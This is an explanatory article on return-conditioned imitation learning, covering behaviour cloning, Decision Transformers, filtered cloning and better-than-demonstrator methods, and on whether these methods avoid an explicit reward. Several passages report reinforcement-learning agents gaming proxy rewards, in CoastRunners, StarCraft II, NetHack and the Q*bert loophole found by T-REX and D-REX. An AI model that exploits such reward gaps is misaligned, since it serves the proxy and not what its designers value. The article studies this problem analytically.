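# Whether return-conditioned imitation avoids the need for an explicitly specified reward

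## Imitating behaviour on request for a given score

Return-conditioned imitation is a machine-learning method that trains a system to copy recorded behaviour, with each recording's score included in the input. After training, the user supplies a high score and the system produces the kind of behaviour that went with high scores in the recordings. It can therefore do better than the average person or program that supplied the recordings, without searching for whatever behaviour a reward function rates highest. This has led some people to hope that designers who use the method will not need to spell out what they value.

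A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a situation into an action or into a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the record of one episode's observations and actions from start to finish, and its label is the score attached to it. Suppose a courier robot has ten recorded shifts, each a trajectory, and an app labels each shift with the number of deliveries made. The ten labels are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, with a mean of 4.9.

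### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use the ten shifts is to ignore their labels and copy everything. This is behaviour cloning, which engineers tried on self-driving vehicles as early as 1988. For each recorded situation s, training adjusts the network to make the demonstrator's action a more probable. The usual measure of error is −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to the recorded action. The error is 0.69 if that probability is one half and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

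In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) give the standard reason for using imitation, which is that in many tasks, such as robotic grasping, the right behaviour is easy to demonstrate but a reward that would produce it is hard to design. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

The weakness is that the error measure counts a clumsy action exactly as much as a skilful one. Foster and colleagues judge a clone by how far its average return (its total reward, on a reward function that the clone never observes) falls short of the demonstrator's, and they do not assume that the demonstrator is any good. A perfect clone has no shortfall, so it only matches the demonstrator. An imperfect clone usually does worse, because a small slip early in an episode can lead to situations that no recording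 covers, where its next prediction is worse. Under the older analysis, this shortfall could grow with the square of the episode's length when every step carries reward. Foster and colleagues proved that training on the logarithmic error reduces this to linear growth, at least for demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation and policies that use one set of parameters at every step.

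A robot experiment shows how closely a clone resembles its data. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) cloned human teleoperators on a simulated task, placing a square nut on a rod. The dataset sorts operators into groups, including Better and Worse. When a single grasp was enough, the Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the Better ones to get from grasp to success. Policies cloned from the Worse operators took 1.95 times as long as policies cloned from the Better ones. With 100 demonstrations per policy and a 25-second limit, clones of the Worse group succeeded in 35% of attempts and clones of the Better group in 55%. With a 100-second limit, the success rates were 52% and 57%, so most of the gap on this task came from inherited slowness. On a second task, moving a can between bins, extra time closed only about a quarter of the gap.

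Policies trained on half Better and half Worse demonstrations succeeded in 47% of attempts within 100 seconds, a lower rate than policies trained on either group alone. Their input did not identify who gave each demonstration. Guo and colleagues did not test whether such a label would have helped, but it is an obvious thing to try, and return-conditioned imitation in effect does so by using a score as the label.

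### Why a written reward is usually a proxy

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error rather than from a demonstrator, so it can find behaviour that no human has shown it. Its designers write a reward function, an explicit rule that assigns a number to any situation and action, including ones that nobody has recorded. The agent learns to raise its return, the sum of rewards over a trajectory. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so far outside human convention that players suspected an operator's mistake, and AlphaGo went on to win that game.

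The same search also finds the gaps in a badly chosen reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their makers, several of which involve such gaps. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's points as the reward, assuming that points would go with finishing the race. The agent instead circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire repeatedly and did not finish the course, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players. A StarCraft II exercise rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents let the shields recover so that they could damage them again.

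The dungeon game NetHack suggests that carelessness doesn't explain these cases. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's running score, which goes up with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there.

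The running score is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what the designer values but may not match it. The courier app's count of deliveries is also a proxy. In NetHack, the designers knew what they wanted but could not train on it. In other cases, nobody can write the goal down precisely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a suitably polite tone in conversation.

### Adding the score to the input

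Return-conditioned imitation keeps the training procedure of behaviour cloning and changes what goes into the policy. It has three steps.

1. Score every trajectory in the data. In the standard form the score is the return, written g.
2. Train the policy to predict each recorded action from the situation together with the score that the trajectory earned.
3. When using the policy, put in a desired score, the target, where the recorded score used to go. (Some versions lower the target as rewards come in.)

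Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the loss that training minimises as

L(π) = − Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

where the sum runs over every step t of every trajectory. For behaviour cloning the term would be −log π(aₜ | sₜ). The g is the whole difference, and it enters as a fixed number that came with the recording. Training does not try to make g larger.

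With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result has a simple form. Let β(a | s) be how often the demonstrators took action a in situation s. Then the policy for a target g is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

This is Bayes' rule. The fraction compares how often the score g followed that action with how often it followed the situation overall. Suppose the demonstrators turned left at some corner 20% of the time, and a final score of 8 was three times as common after a left turn as overall. With a target of 8, the policy turns left 60% of the time. An action that no demonstrator took has β = 0, so its probability stays at zero whatever the target. Conditioning thus reweights the actions already in the data, and how strongly it shifts the policy towards high scores depends on how rare those scores are.

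If the courier robot's policy learned the ten shifts well but ignored their labels, it would produce each shift about one time in ten. A policy that used the labels would produce one of the two shifts labelled 5 when given a target of 5, and the one shift labelled 8 when given a target of 8. A real network with more data would also blend shifts with similar labels, so shifts labelled 6 would influence its behaviour when the target is 7.

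*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider family of methods in which the condition can be a return or any other outcome computed from the trajectory, such as a place the robot later reached. The recorded actions then serve as demonstrations of how to bring about the outcome that occurred.

### Origins

Before 2019 there was a standard argument that no method like this could work in general, because imitation requires knowing the right action in each situation, whereas a reward only indicates how good the chosen action was. In 2004, Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich considered whether a reinforcement-learning problem could be turned completely into a supervised one and concluded, "In general, there is no way to do this."

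*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019, with drafts going back to 2017) gets round the argument by changing the task. The system no longer predicts reward but receives it as an input, in a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Any past stretch of behaviour is a correct example of obeying the command to earn the reward it earned in the time it took. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) turns the idea into a working algorithm and illustrates it with a toy world of four states. From the start, one action earns 2 points and leads to a state where the only move loses 1 point. Another action earns 1 point. When asked for 1 point in two steps, the policy takes the action worth 2 and then loses a point. When asked for 1 point in one step, it takes the action worth 1, although an agent that maximised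 its reward over that step would take the action worth 2.

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) independently introduced nearly the same method in the same year. The method's central observation is that a poor trajectory is optimal supervision for matching the reward that it got. The courier shift labelled 2, for example, is a perfect demonstration of how to deliver two parcels, even though it is a poor guide to the job in general. The paper reported that the method fell well short of the best reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time.

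The approach gained wider attention with the Decision Transformer of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), which used the type of network behind language models. It reads a trajectory as a sequence of returns still to come, situations and actions, and learns from a fixed dataset without practising in the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that it averaged 74.7 points on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, against 47.7 for behaviour cloning and 54.2 for an established method that estimates the value of actions. The type of network mattered less than the conditioning. Emmons and colleagues obtained competitive scores from a small two-layer network, provided they tuned its size and chose carefully what to condition on. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then named this family of methods "return-conditioned supervised learning".

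Return-conditioned imitation does not always outperform behaviour cloning. When nearly all the recorded behaviour is good, requesting a high score does little to change which behaviour is imitated. Rawat simulated a shop pricing perishable stock, using data from a pricing rule that was already close to optimal. Behaviour cloning reached 96.8% of the optimum, a small return-conditioned network 97.0%, and a Decision Transformer 96.3%.

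### Three things a method might avoid

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a post about this family of methods, uses an analogy to explain why conditioning might be safer than maximising a reward. Maximising a reward is like searching for the image that a cat-recognition program rates most strongly as a cat, which produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. Conditioning is like asking for a typical image from among those labelled "cat", which is a better way to get a picture of a cat. Another post, *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, argues despite its title that conditioning still exploits human raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme, because the problem is the policies that get the highest scores, however one finds them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to please human raters.)

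Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "avoiding reward", which can mean that a method does without any of the following:

- a reward function that someone can evaluate anywhere, including in situations that never occurred in the data;
- a step that maximises reward;
- any statement at all of what counts as good.

There is a good case that return-conditioned imitation avoids the need for a reward function that can be evaluated. The loss uses one number per trajectory, which can come from a formula, a customer or a supervisor. The early experiments hardly tested this, because their labels were sums of rewards from simulators and games, for which somebody had already written a reward function. Whether the method needs the reward's definition also depends on what it is conditioned on. When Emmons and colleagues conditioned on a goal location in a maze instead of a return, they noted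 that this assumed knowledge of how the reward was defined, whereas return conditioning needs only samples of the reward.

The loss has no maximising step, but it is less clear that the method as a whole avoids one. Kumar and colleagues derive their algorithm by maximising expected return while keeping the distribution of trajectories close to that of the data. The solution combines ordinary imitation, conditioned on the score, with a rule for choosing target scores that gives exponentially more weight to high ones. Someone who trains a policy by imitation and then asks it for the best score on record is doing a little of this target selection by hand.

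Behaviour cloning needs no statement of what counts as good, apart from the choice of whom to copy. Return-conditioned imitation does need one, because it cannot be run without labels, and a label that ranks one shift above another is such a statement, though a much shorter one than a reward function. It may not be easier to get right, as the courier data show. Nobody wrote a rule for valuing every turn in every street, and nobody searched for the behaviour with the highest count, but the label was still wrong. In the shift labelled 9, five of the parcels went to wrong doors and the app counted them anyway. The correct figure is 4, which lowers the mean of the ten shifts from 4.9 to 4.4. A policy that faithfully reproduces that shift delivers four parcels to the right doors, slightly fewer than a plain clone of all ten shifts would deliver on average.

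## Where reward information enters, and what is left without it

A designer who uses return-conditioned imitation supplies reward information when labelling the recordings and when choosing the target return. The Decision Transformer, in its usual form, also needs reward information while it runs, to track how much reward the policy has earned so far. Without any of this information, only behaviour cloning remains. This dependence on reward information would hold even for a perfect network with unlimited data.

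### Labels, targets and rewards earned along the way

In the formula for the ideal policy, all the reward information is in the fraction that multiplies the demonstrators' behaviour β. A network can learn this fraction only from labels. If the score g follows every action equally often, the fraction is 1 for every action and the policy equals β.

Training does not favour high labels, so the preference for them comes from the user. The user has to know that more is better and which numbers will work. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of the Decision Transformer generally start with a target above the highest return theoretically possible, although targets too high or too low impair performance. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task. On one dataset, a target of 100 produced a return of 70, and a target of 110 produced 105.

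The best target return can't be determined from the recordings alone. Someone has to run the policy and score the result, so tuning uses further reward information that the training loss doesn't show. Choosing the network also requires this test. Emmons and colleagues compared settings that predicted held-out actions almost equally well and found that their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. The theory also depends on a suitable target. To prove that conditioning can find a near-optimal policy, Brandfonbrener and colleagues had to assume that the user already knows the right value to ask for.

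Chen and colleagues label each step in their data with the return still to come, not the total for the episode. The policy therefore needs reward during use, because the software must subtract each reward from the target as it arrives. A courier robot asked for 8 deliveries starts the day with a target of 8, and after three deliveries the target is 5. The software has to keep counting while the robot works, and if it counts a parcel left at the wrong door, the target wrongly falls by one. Without the count, the target would still be 8 in the last hour of the shift, which would be unlike anything in the recordings.

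Several variants do not need to subtract each step's reward from a target return. The simplest gives every step of a trajectory the same label, such as the total return or a 1 for success. Chen and colleagues tested something very close to this by withholding all reward until the last step of each episode. On three datasets from a simulated one-legged hopper, the Decision Transformer's scores fell from 107.6 to 107.3, from 67.6 to 60.7 and from 82.7 to 78.5, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. So on this task at least, the running count was not essential. Conditioning on a place to reach also avoids the subtraction, though the user then has to know that the reward is for getting there.

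Other variants predict the target return. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes two: the Autotuned Decision Transformer, which uses learned estimates of how valuable situations and actions are, and Reinformer, which uses a network trained to estimate the return still to come. The user no longer has to choose a target or measure reward while the model is in use, but both predictors learn from rewards in the training data.

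A third design sounds similar but still requires reward information. The original Decision Transformer reads its earlier targets as well as the current one. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the difference between two successive targets is the reward earned in between, which adds nothing to what the observations and actions already contain under the standard model of such problems. Removing the earlier targets shortened the input by a third and raised scores. The policy still needs the current target, and updating it means subtracting each reward as it is earned.

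### Three changes to the courier's labels

We can test the dependence argument on the courier's ten shifts, whose labels run from 2 to 9. Each thought experiment below changes the labels but not the recorded observations or actions.

Suppose the ten labels are shuffled among the shifts at random. With so few shifts, a network could memorise which one received the 8 and reproduce it on request. But that shift is equally likely to be any of the ten, so its expected delivery count is 4.9, the average of the data. With thousands of shifts, the labels would be unrelated to how the shifts were driven, and the fraction in the formula would be 1 everywhere. A request for 8 would then produce the ordinary mix of good and bad shifts, so the method would amount to behaviour cloning with a useless extra input.

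Suppose we replace each return label with 11 minus itself, so that the shift with 9 deliveries is labeled 2 and the shift with 2 deliveries is labeled 9. A user who asks for the highest return now gets the behavior from the worst shift in the data. The training loss doesn't reveal the change, because the reversal only renames the labels and the network can still predict the recorded actions as well as before.

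The labels still separate busy shifts from idle ones, and a request for 2 would produce the busiest. The user has lost only the knowledge of which end of the scale is good, and can recover it only by watching the robot and judging the results. (With correct labels, a user can get bad behaviour on purpose by setting a low target, just as one can ask a language model trained on rated answers for a bad one.)

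Suppose two designers correct the app's error about the wrong doors, so that the shift labelled 9 counts as 4 and the highest count is 8. In the shift with 8 deliveries, the robot saved time by passing very close to pedestrians three times. One designer considers this acceptable. The other deducts a point for each close pass, which reduces the 8 to a 5. When each asks for the highest score on their own scale, the first gets a robot that makes 8 deliveries and frightens three pedestrians, and the second gets a robot that makes 6. The recordings show the close passes, but the designers can't determine from them whether two more deliveries are worth frightening those pedestrians.

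The designers could keep both scores. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the label to be a list of several returns, so a shift could be labelled with one number for deliveries and another for close passes. The user would then have to request a combination of the two, and the disagreement would be about the target instead of the labels. Chen and colleagues recognised a cruder version of this problem, warning that "reward design by nefarious actors" could lead to unintended behaviour in a system that acts on requested returns.

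The recordings alone therefore cannot determine which behaviour is better. Demonstrators are often trying to do well, so common behaviour is probably decent. Some methods even exceed their demonstrators without any quality labels, but they assume something about the demonstrators that the recordings do not establish.

Real datasets can also reduce the effect of wrong reward labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained Decision Transformers on random and negated rewards. Performance changed little on some datasets, but on one that mixed mediocre and expert running, it fell as the labels moved further from the true rewards.

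### How far a simple filter gets

If the labels mainly serve to identify good trajectories, then discarding the low-scoring ones and cloning the rest should work about as well as return conditioning. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods in 2021 on eight datasets of simulated movement. Plain cloning averaged 39.5, and cloning only the top-scoring 10% of the data averaged 56.7. They reported an average of 56.1 for the Decision Transformer, although the eight scores in their table average 54.9.

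The result held up when Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison in settings where reward arrives only at the end of a trajectory (*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*). The filter beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine movement datasets. Its network was about half the size and trained in about a third of the time.

| Study and data | Cloning everything | Cloning the best | Decision Transformer |
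|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 8 movement datasets | 39.5 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| Emmons and colleagues, 12 movement datasets | 39.6 | 56.2 | 57.0 |
| Omori and colleagues, 9 movement datasets | 38.7 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| Emmons and colleagues, 6 maze datasets | 16.7 | 41.4 | 19.8 |
| Omori and colleagues, 2 robot-arm tasks (% success) | 45 | 89 | 86 |
| Chen and colleagues, key and door (% success) | 1.4 | 69.9 | 71.8 |

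"The best" means the top 10% by return for the movement datasets, and the successful trajectories for the others.

The key-and-door task shows how much the reward labels contribute. An agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends up in a room with a door. It earns a reward for reaching the door only if it picked up the key at the start. The training data are 1,000 trajectories of random actions. A policy cloned from them succeeds 1.4% of the time, no better than acting at random. Adding one bit per trajectory, marking whether it succeeded, raises the success rate to about 70%. It makes little difference whether the policy is conditioned on that bit or trained only on the successful trajectories.

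Omori and colleagues' explanation is that a label recording only success or failure just marks which trajectories are good and which are bad. Emmons and colleagues saw much the same thing with numerical returns. They trained a policy on a mixture of mediocre and expert walking, then requested a range of returns. The policy performed at either the mediocre or the expert level, never in between. They described this as "mimicking a subset of the demonstrations" without an explicit filter.

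The filter's success means the method needs less from a reward, because a filter uses only the order of the scores. Doubling or squaring every positive score would leave the same trajectories in the top 10%. The filter also has no target to tune and requires no reward measurements during use. It does need a cut-off, and Chen and colleagues note that finding the best one requires testing the resulting policies in the environment.

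The filter also makes the dependence on reward information hard to overlook, because someone has to choose which shifts to copy. With the app's original labels, a top-10% filter keeps one courier shift, which is labelled 9 but should be 4. A top-20% filter adds the shift labelled 8 and raises the average true return to 6.

Conditioning has an advantage over filtering when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues also trained on Atari games, using 1% of a large archive of recorded play. In Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, plain cloning 138.9 and cloning of the top 10% only 28.5. In Pong, the scores were 106.1, 85.2 and 2.5. A tenth of a small dataset was apparently too little to learn the game from, whereas a conditioned policy could also learn the basics from weak play. The analysis by Brandfonbrener and colleagues supports this explanation. A filter that keeps a fraction ρ of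 N trajectories learns from ρN of them, while conditioning learns from all N but has to learn a more complicated function.

Neither filtering by score nor conditioning on it helps when no trajectories are better than the rest. In one dataset used by Emmons and colleagues, every human demonstration completes the whole sequence of kitchen tasks. On this dataset, plain cloning scored 65.0, filtered cloning 4.0 and the return-conditioned policy 1.5.

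### Policies that barely change with the target

Return conditioning is supposed to produce a range of policies from a single network, whereas a filter produces only one. A user could then ask for 4 deliveries on a quiet day and 8 on a busy one. Chen and colleagues reported that requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task they examined, but later measurements have been less encouraging.

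Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, requested seven evenly spaced returns, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of each dataset, and measured how far the achieved return was from the request. With the lowest target scaled to 0 and the highest to 100, a policy that always achieved a return of 50, whatever the target, would have an average error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer's error for a simulated four-legged "ant" was 23.2 on one dataset and 37.3 on another, so on the second it did worse than that policy. Its errors were much lower on some other datasets, including 7.2 and 8.1 for two of the walking and running tasks.

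Tanaka and colleagues traced the problem to the network's attention mechanism, which divides a fixed amount of weight among the inputs. In the ant policy, most of the weight went to the observed situations and very little to the target. Whatever the starting target, the policy kept earning reward at a nearly constant rate long after it had reached the requested total, so the remaining target ended far below zero. They redesigned the network so that the target had its own route to the action. Across twelve datasets of simulated movement, the average error fell from 19.5 to 10.8.

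Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested more methods over a wider range of targets. They measured root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. If targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scores 50 has an error of about 29. On a dataset of mediocre running by a simulated two-legged "cheetah", the Decision Transformer's error was 29.2, and four newer methods had errors between 25.2 and 28.9. Most of them behaved almost the same way whatever the target.

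Part of that error was unavoidable for an imitator, because the recordings came from a single mediocre policy and contained no expert running to copy. The Decision Transformer's error was still 19.8 on the dataset that mixes mediocre and expert running, where a lack of expert examples cannot explain it.

| Method | Average error over nine datasets |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.6 |
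| QT, which adds a learned value function to push scores up | 34.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, Yang and Zhang's method | 9.0 |

QT shows that a method can score highly without matching its target return closely. It outscored the Decision Transformer on all nine datasets when given a high target, but it matched targets less closely because it favours high-value actions whatever the target is. The earlier redesign was also less reliable than its first results suggested. On one cheetah dataset its error was 50.2, compared with 30.9 for the original.

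Q-ALIGN DT works by adding more reward information. It trains a second network, Q, to estimate the return that will follow each action. During training, it shifts the target return up or down, compares the actions the policy chooses before and after, and penalises the policy if a higher target led to an action with a lower estimated value (or a lower target to a higher one). On the mixed cheetah data, this cut the error to 1.2, and the simulated cheetah ran faster as the target return rose.

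Yang and Zhang's method for making a policy follow its target return still leads to maximisation when the target is extreme. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that as the target grows without limit, the policy chooses whichever action has the highest estimated value.

If a policy's actions do not vary with the target at all, it is in the same position as one trained on shuffled labels and has no way to beat plain cloning. Insensitivity to the target is therefore not evidence that these policies manage without reward information. The mediocre cheetah data show this almost exactly. In the comparison by Emmons and colleagues, plain cloning scored 42.6 on those data, the top-10% filter 42.5 and the Decision Transformer 42.6. On the mixed data, cloning scored 55.2 and the Decision Transformer 86.8, so the label evidently helped, even though the policy could not match intermediate targets.

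### The same economy in offline reinforcement learning

Return-conditioned imitation has the advantage of not needing a reward function that can be evaluated in new situations, but other methods share this advantage. Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of recordings, and its value-based methods also get reward information only from the data. Each record contains a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. From these records, the method estimates how much return to expect after each action, then favours actions with high estimates.

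Value-based methods are also serious competitors to return conditioning. On the nine walking and running datasets where the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 in 2021, Conservative Q-Learning, a standard value-based method, averaged 63.9. Chen and colleagues also give an average of 54.2 for Conservative Q-Learning, which includes a fourth task. Value-based methods can join the good half of one trajectory to the good half of another, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues show return conditioning cannot do in general, and they don't require anyone to choose a target return.

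Return conditioning does work with a less detailed reward. When Chen and colleagues moved all the reward to the end of each episode, Conservative Q-Learning's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0 on a hopper dataset where the Decision Transformer's barely changed. One score per episode is far easier to collect than a score for every step, which matters if the scores come from people. However, filtered cloning also needs only one score per episode, and it is a simpler method.

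Value-based methods also differ in that they optimise a learned value estimate. Chen and colleagues conjecture that this optimisation exploits errors in the estimate, and that their own method needs fewer safeguards because it skips this step. The argument that conditioning is safer than offline reinforcement learning therefore has to rest mainly on the absence of this optimisation, since both start from rewards that somebody has already assigned.

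## Exceeding demonstrators without quality labels

Return conditioning needs informative labels to outperform plain cloning, but other methods have outperformed the people and programs they learned from with no scores, rankings or ratings in the training data. Each of these methods relied on an assumption about the demonstrators instead of labels.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose three demonstrators choose between left and right at many junctions. Each always makes the same choice at a given junction and is right at 60% of them, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8% of junctions. With 101 such demonstrators, the majority would be right at about 98%.

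An ordinary clone learns how often the group turns left at each junction and turns left equally often, instead of taking this vote, so it is right 60% of the time. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if every demonstrator contributes equally in every situation, a perfect clone's average reward is the mean of the demonstrators' average rewards, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's.

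A cloned policy can follow the majority vote of its demonstrators if the user lowers its temperature, a setting that controls how it picks actions. At a temperature of 1, the policy takes each action with the probability it learned. Lower temperatures favour the likelier actions, usually by raising each probability to the power of 1 over the temperature and rescaling. A 60:40 split becomes 69:31 at 0.5 and 98:2 at 0.1. Near zero, the policy almost always does what most demonstrators did. One demonstrator is enough if the mistakes are random slips and not habits, because the right action is then the most common one in every situation.

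Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. From about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, they kept only those of players rated below a cap. They then trained a network of the type used in language models to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time. The network was not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The result of each game appeared only at the end of its record, too late to help predict the moves. Each trained model played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

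At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The 1000 model was about 500 points stronger than the best player it had learned from. Neither model beat its cap at ordinary temperatures. Ratings were used to set the caps, but this only removed better players from the training data, so it can't explain the improvement.

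Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000-capped model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This is the expected pattern if weak players usually play sensibly and blunder in different positions.

The model capped at 1500 did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added. They found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the cap rose. This fits their explanation, although three models are too few to establish it. Stronger players presumably share more of their remaining mistakes, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most voters make.

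Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the test with facts about an invented world. Each of 100 simulated experts knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. A language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. On average, 80 of the 100 experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, while the experts who were right all gave the same answer.

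Real errors are less convenient, since non-experts often share the same misconception. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they know. In this second experiment the experts had specialities. With enough of them the model came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. It did better the more closely the experts kept to their specialities. For two experts, a and b, beating both requires that

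E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

where r is how well an expert answers question x and g is that expert's share of the training data on x. The amount somebody writes about a subject stands in for a label here, and it misleads on any subject where the misinformed write the most.

In a third experiment, researchers asked the model questions that combined two facts known to different experts, so no single expert could answer them. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The experts in this experiment wrote only true statements, so the researchers had in effect already filtered the data for quality.

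### Rankings made by adding noise

A vote can only choose among actions that demonstrators took. To go further, a method needs some idea of which direction is better, and a ranking of the demonstrations can supply it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that learns a reward function from ranked trajectories. A network R assigns a number to each situation, and R(A) is the total over trajectory A. For every pair in which B ranks above A, the loss is

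−log [ exp R(B) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) ]

The loss is 0.13 if B's total is 2 higher than A's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. A reinforcement learning agent then maximises R. If the better demonstrations of Breakout clear more bricks than the worse ones, R should keep rising for an agent that clears more bricks than any demonstration does.

With 12 demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was Hero, where T-REX scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

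These rankings came from the games' true scores, so this result doesn't show whether the method can work without labels. Brown and colleagues also tried weaker sources of rankings. Paid online workers compared pairs of videos and agreed with the true scores on 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. For three simulated robots, the demonstrations came from a program that was still being trained, and the researchers ranked later recordings above earlier ones. Most results were about as good as with the true ranking. Nobody had to judge any trajectory, but the method depended on the demonstrator having improved with practice.

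D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, needs neither a ranking nor a demonstrator who improves. It makes its own ranked trajectories:

1. Clone the unranked demonstrations.
2. Run the clone with some of its actions replaced by random ones. For Atari games the chance of a replacement was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with 20 runs at each level.
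3. Rank every less noisy run above every noisier one.
4. Learn a reward function from this ranking, as T-REX does.
5. Train a reinforcement learning agent to maximise it.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The table gives some of the scores. The scores for the clone and for D-REX are the best of three training runs.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
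| Simulated hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 |
| Simulated cheetah | 188 | −116 | 973 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 95 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 |

The assumption that replaces the label is that more noise makes behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues analyse it in a simplified setting with one best action per situation. If there are n possible actions, the clone picks the best one with probability β, and a random action replaces its choice with probability ε, then the chance of a wrong action is

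(1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

The clone's error rate rises with the noise level ε only if β, its accuracy without noise, is greater than 1/n, the accuracy of choosing randomly among n actions. With four actions, a clone that is right 60% of the time errs in 40% of its actions without noise, 57.5% at half noise and 75% at full noise, so ranking less noisy behavior as better is correct. For a clone that is right 20% of the time, the error rates at the same noise levels are 80%, 77.5% and 75%, so the ranking is reversed. On the tasks in the study, performance did fall almost steadily as noise increased, though the researchers needed the true scores to check this.

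This approach can also lead agents to exploit loopholes. In Q*bert, the D-REX agent found a known one that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX also scored over 32,000 in the game by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a trick that no demonstration contained. Both tables count these results as successes because the experiments measure success in points. D-REX removes the human judge, but it still builds a reward function that can score any situation and searches for whatever that function rates highest, two things people hoped return-conditioned imitation would avoid.

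### Estimating who is skilled

Recordings often show who made them, even when nobody has rated the work. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use this information in a method called ILEED. They assume that a single best policy π* exists, and that each demonstrator i follows it imperfectly:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ)/n

Here ρᵢ is the demonstrator's expertise, between 0 and 1, and n is again the number of actions. Suppose a junction has four choices and the best is to turn north. A demonstrator with an expertise of 0.9 goes north 92.5% of the time, and one with 0.2 goes north 40% of the time. Training adjusts π* and all the ρᵢ together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. A demonstrator whose actions are scattered gets a low ρᵢ and has less influence on π*.

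Beliaev and colleagues sorted chess players into five groups by rating and fitted ILEED to their endgames without giving it the ratings. The estimated expertise rose with each rating group, from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest. On the square-nut robot task, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of attempts on average across seven mixtures of good and bad operators, compared with 61.6% for the strongest plain cloning method.

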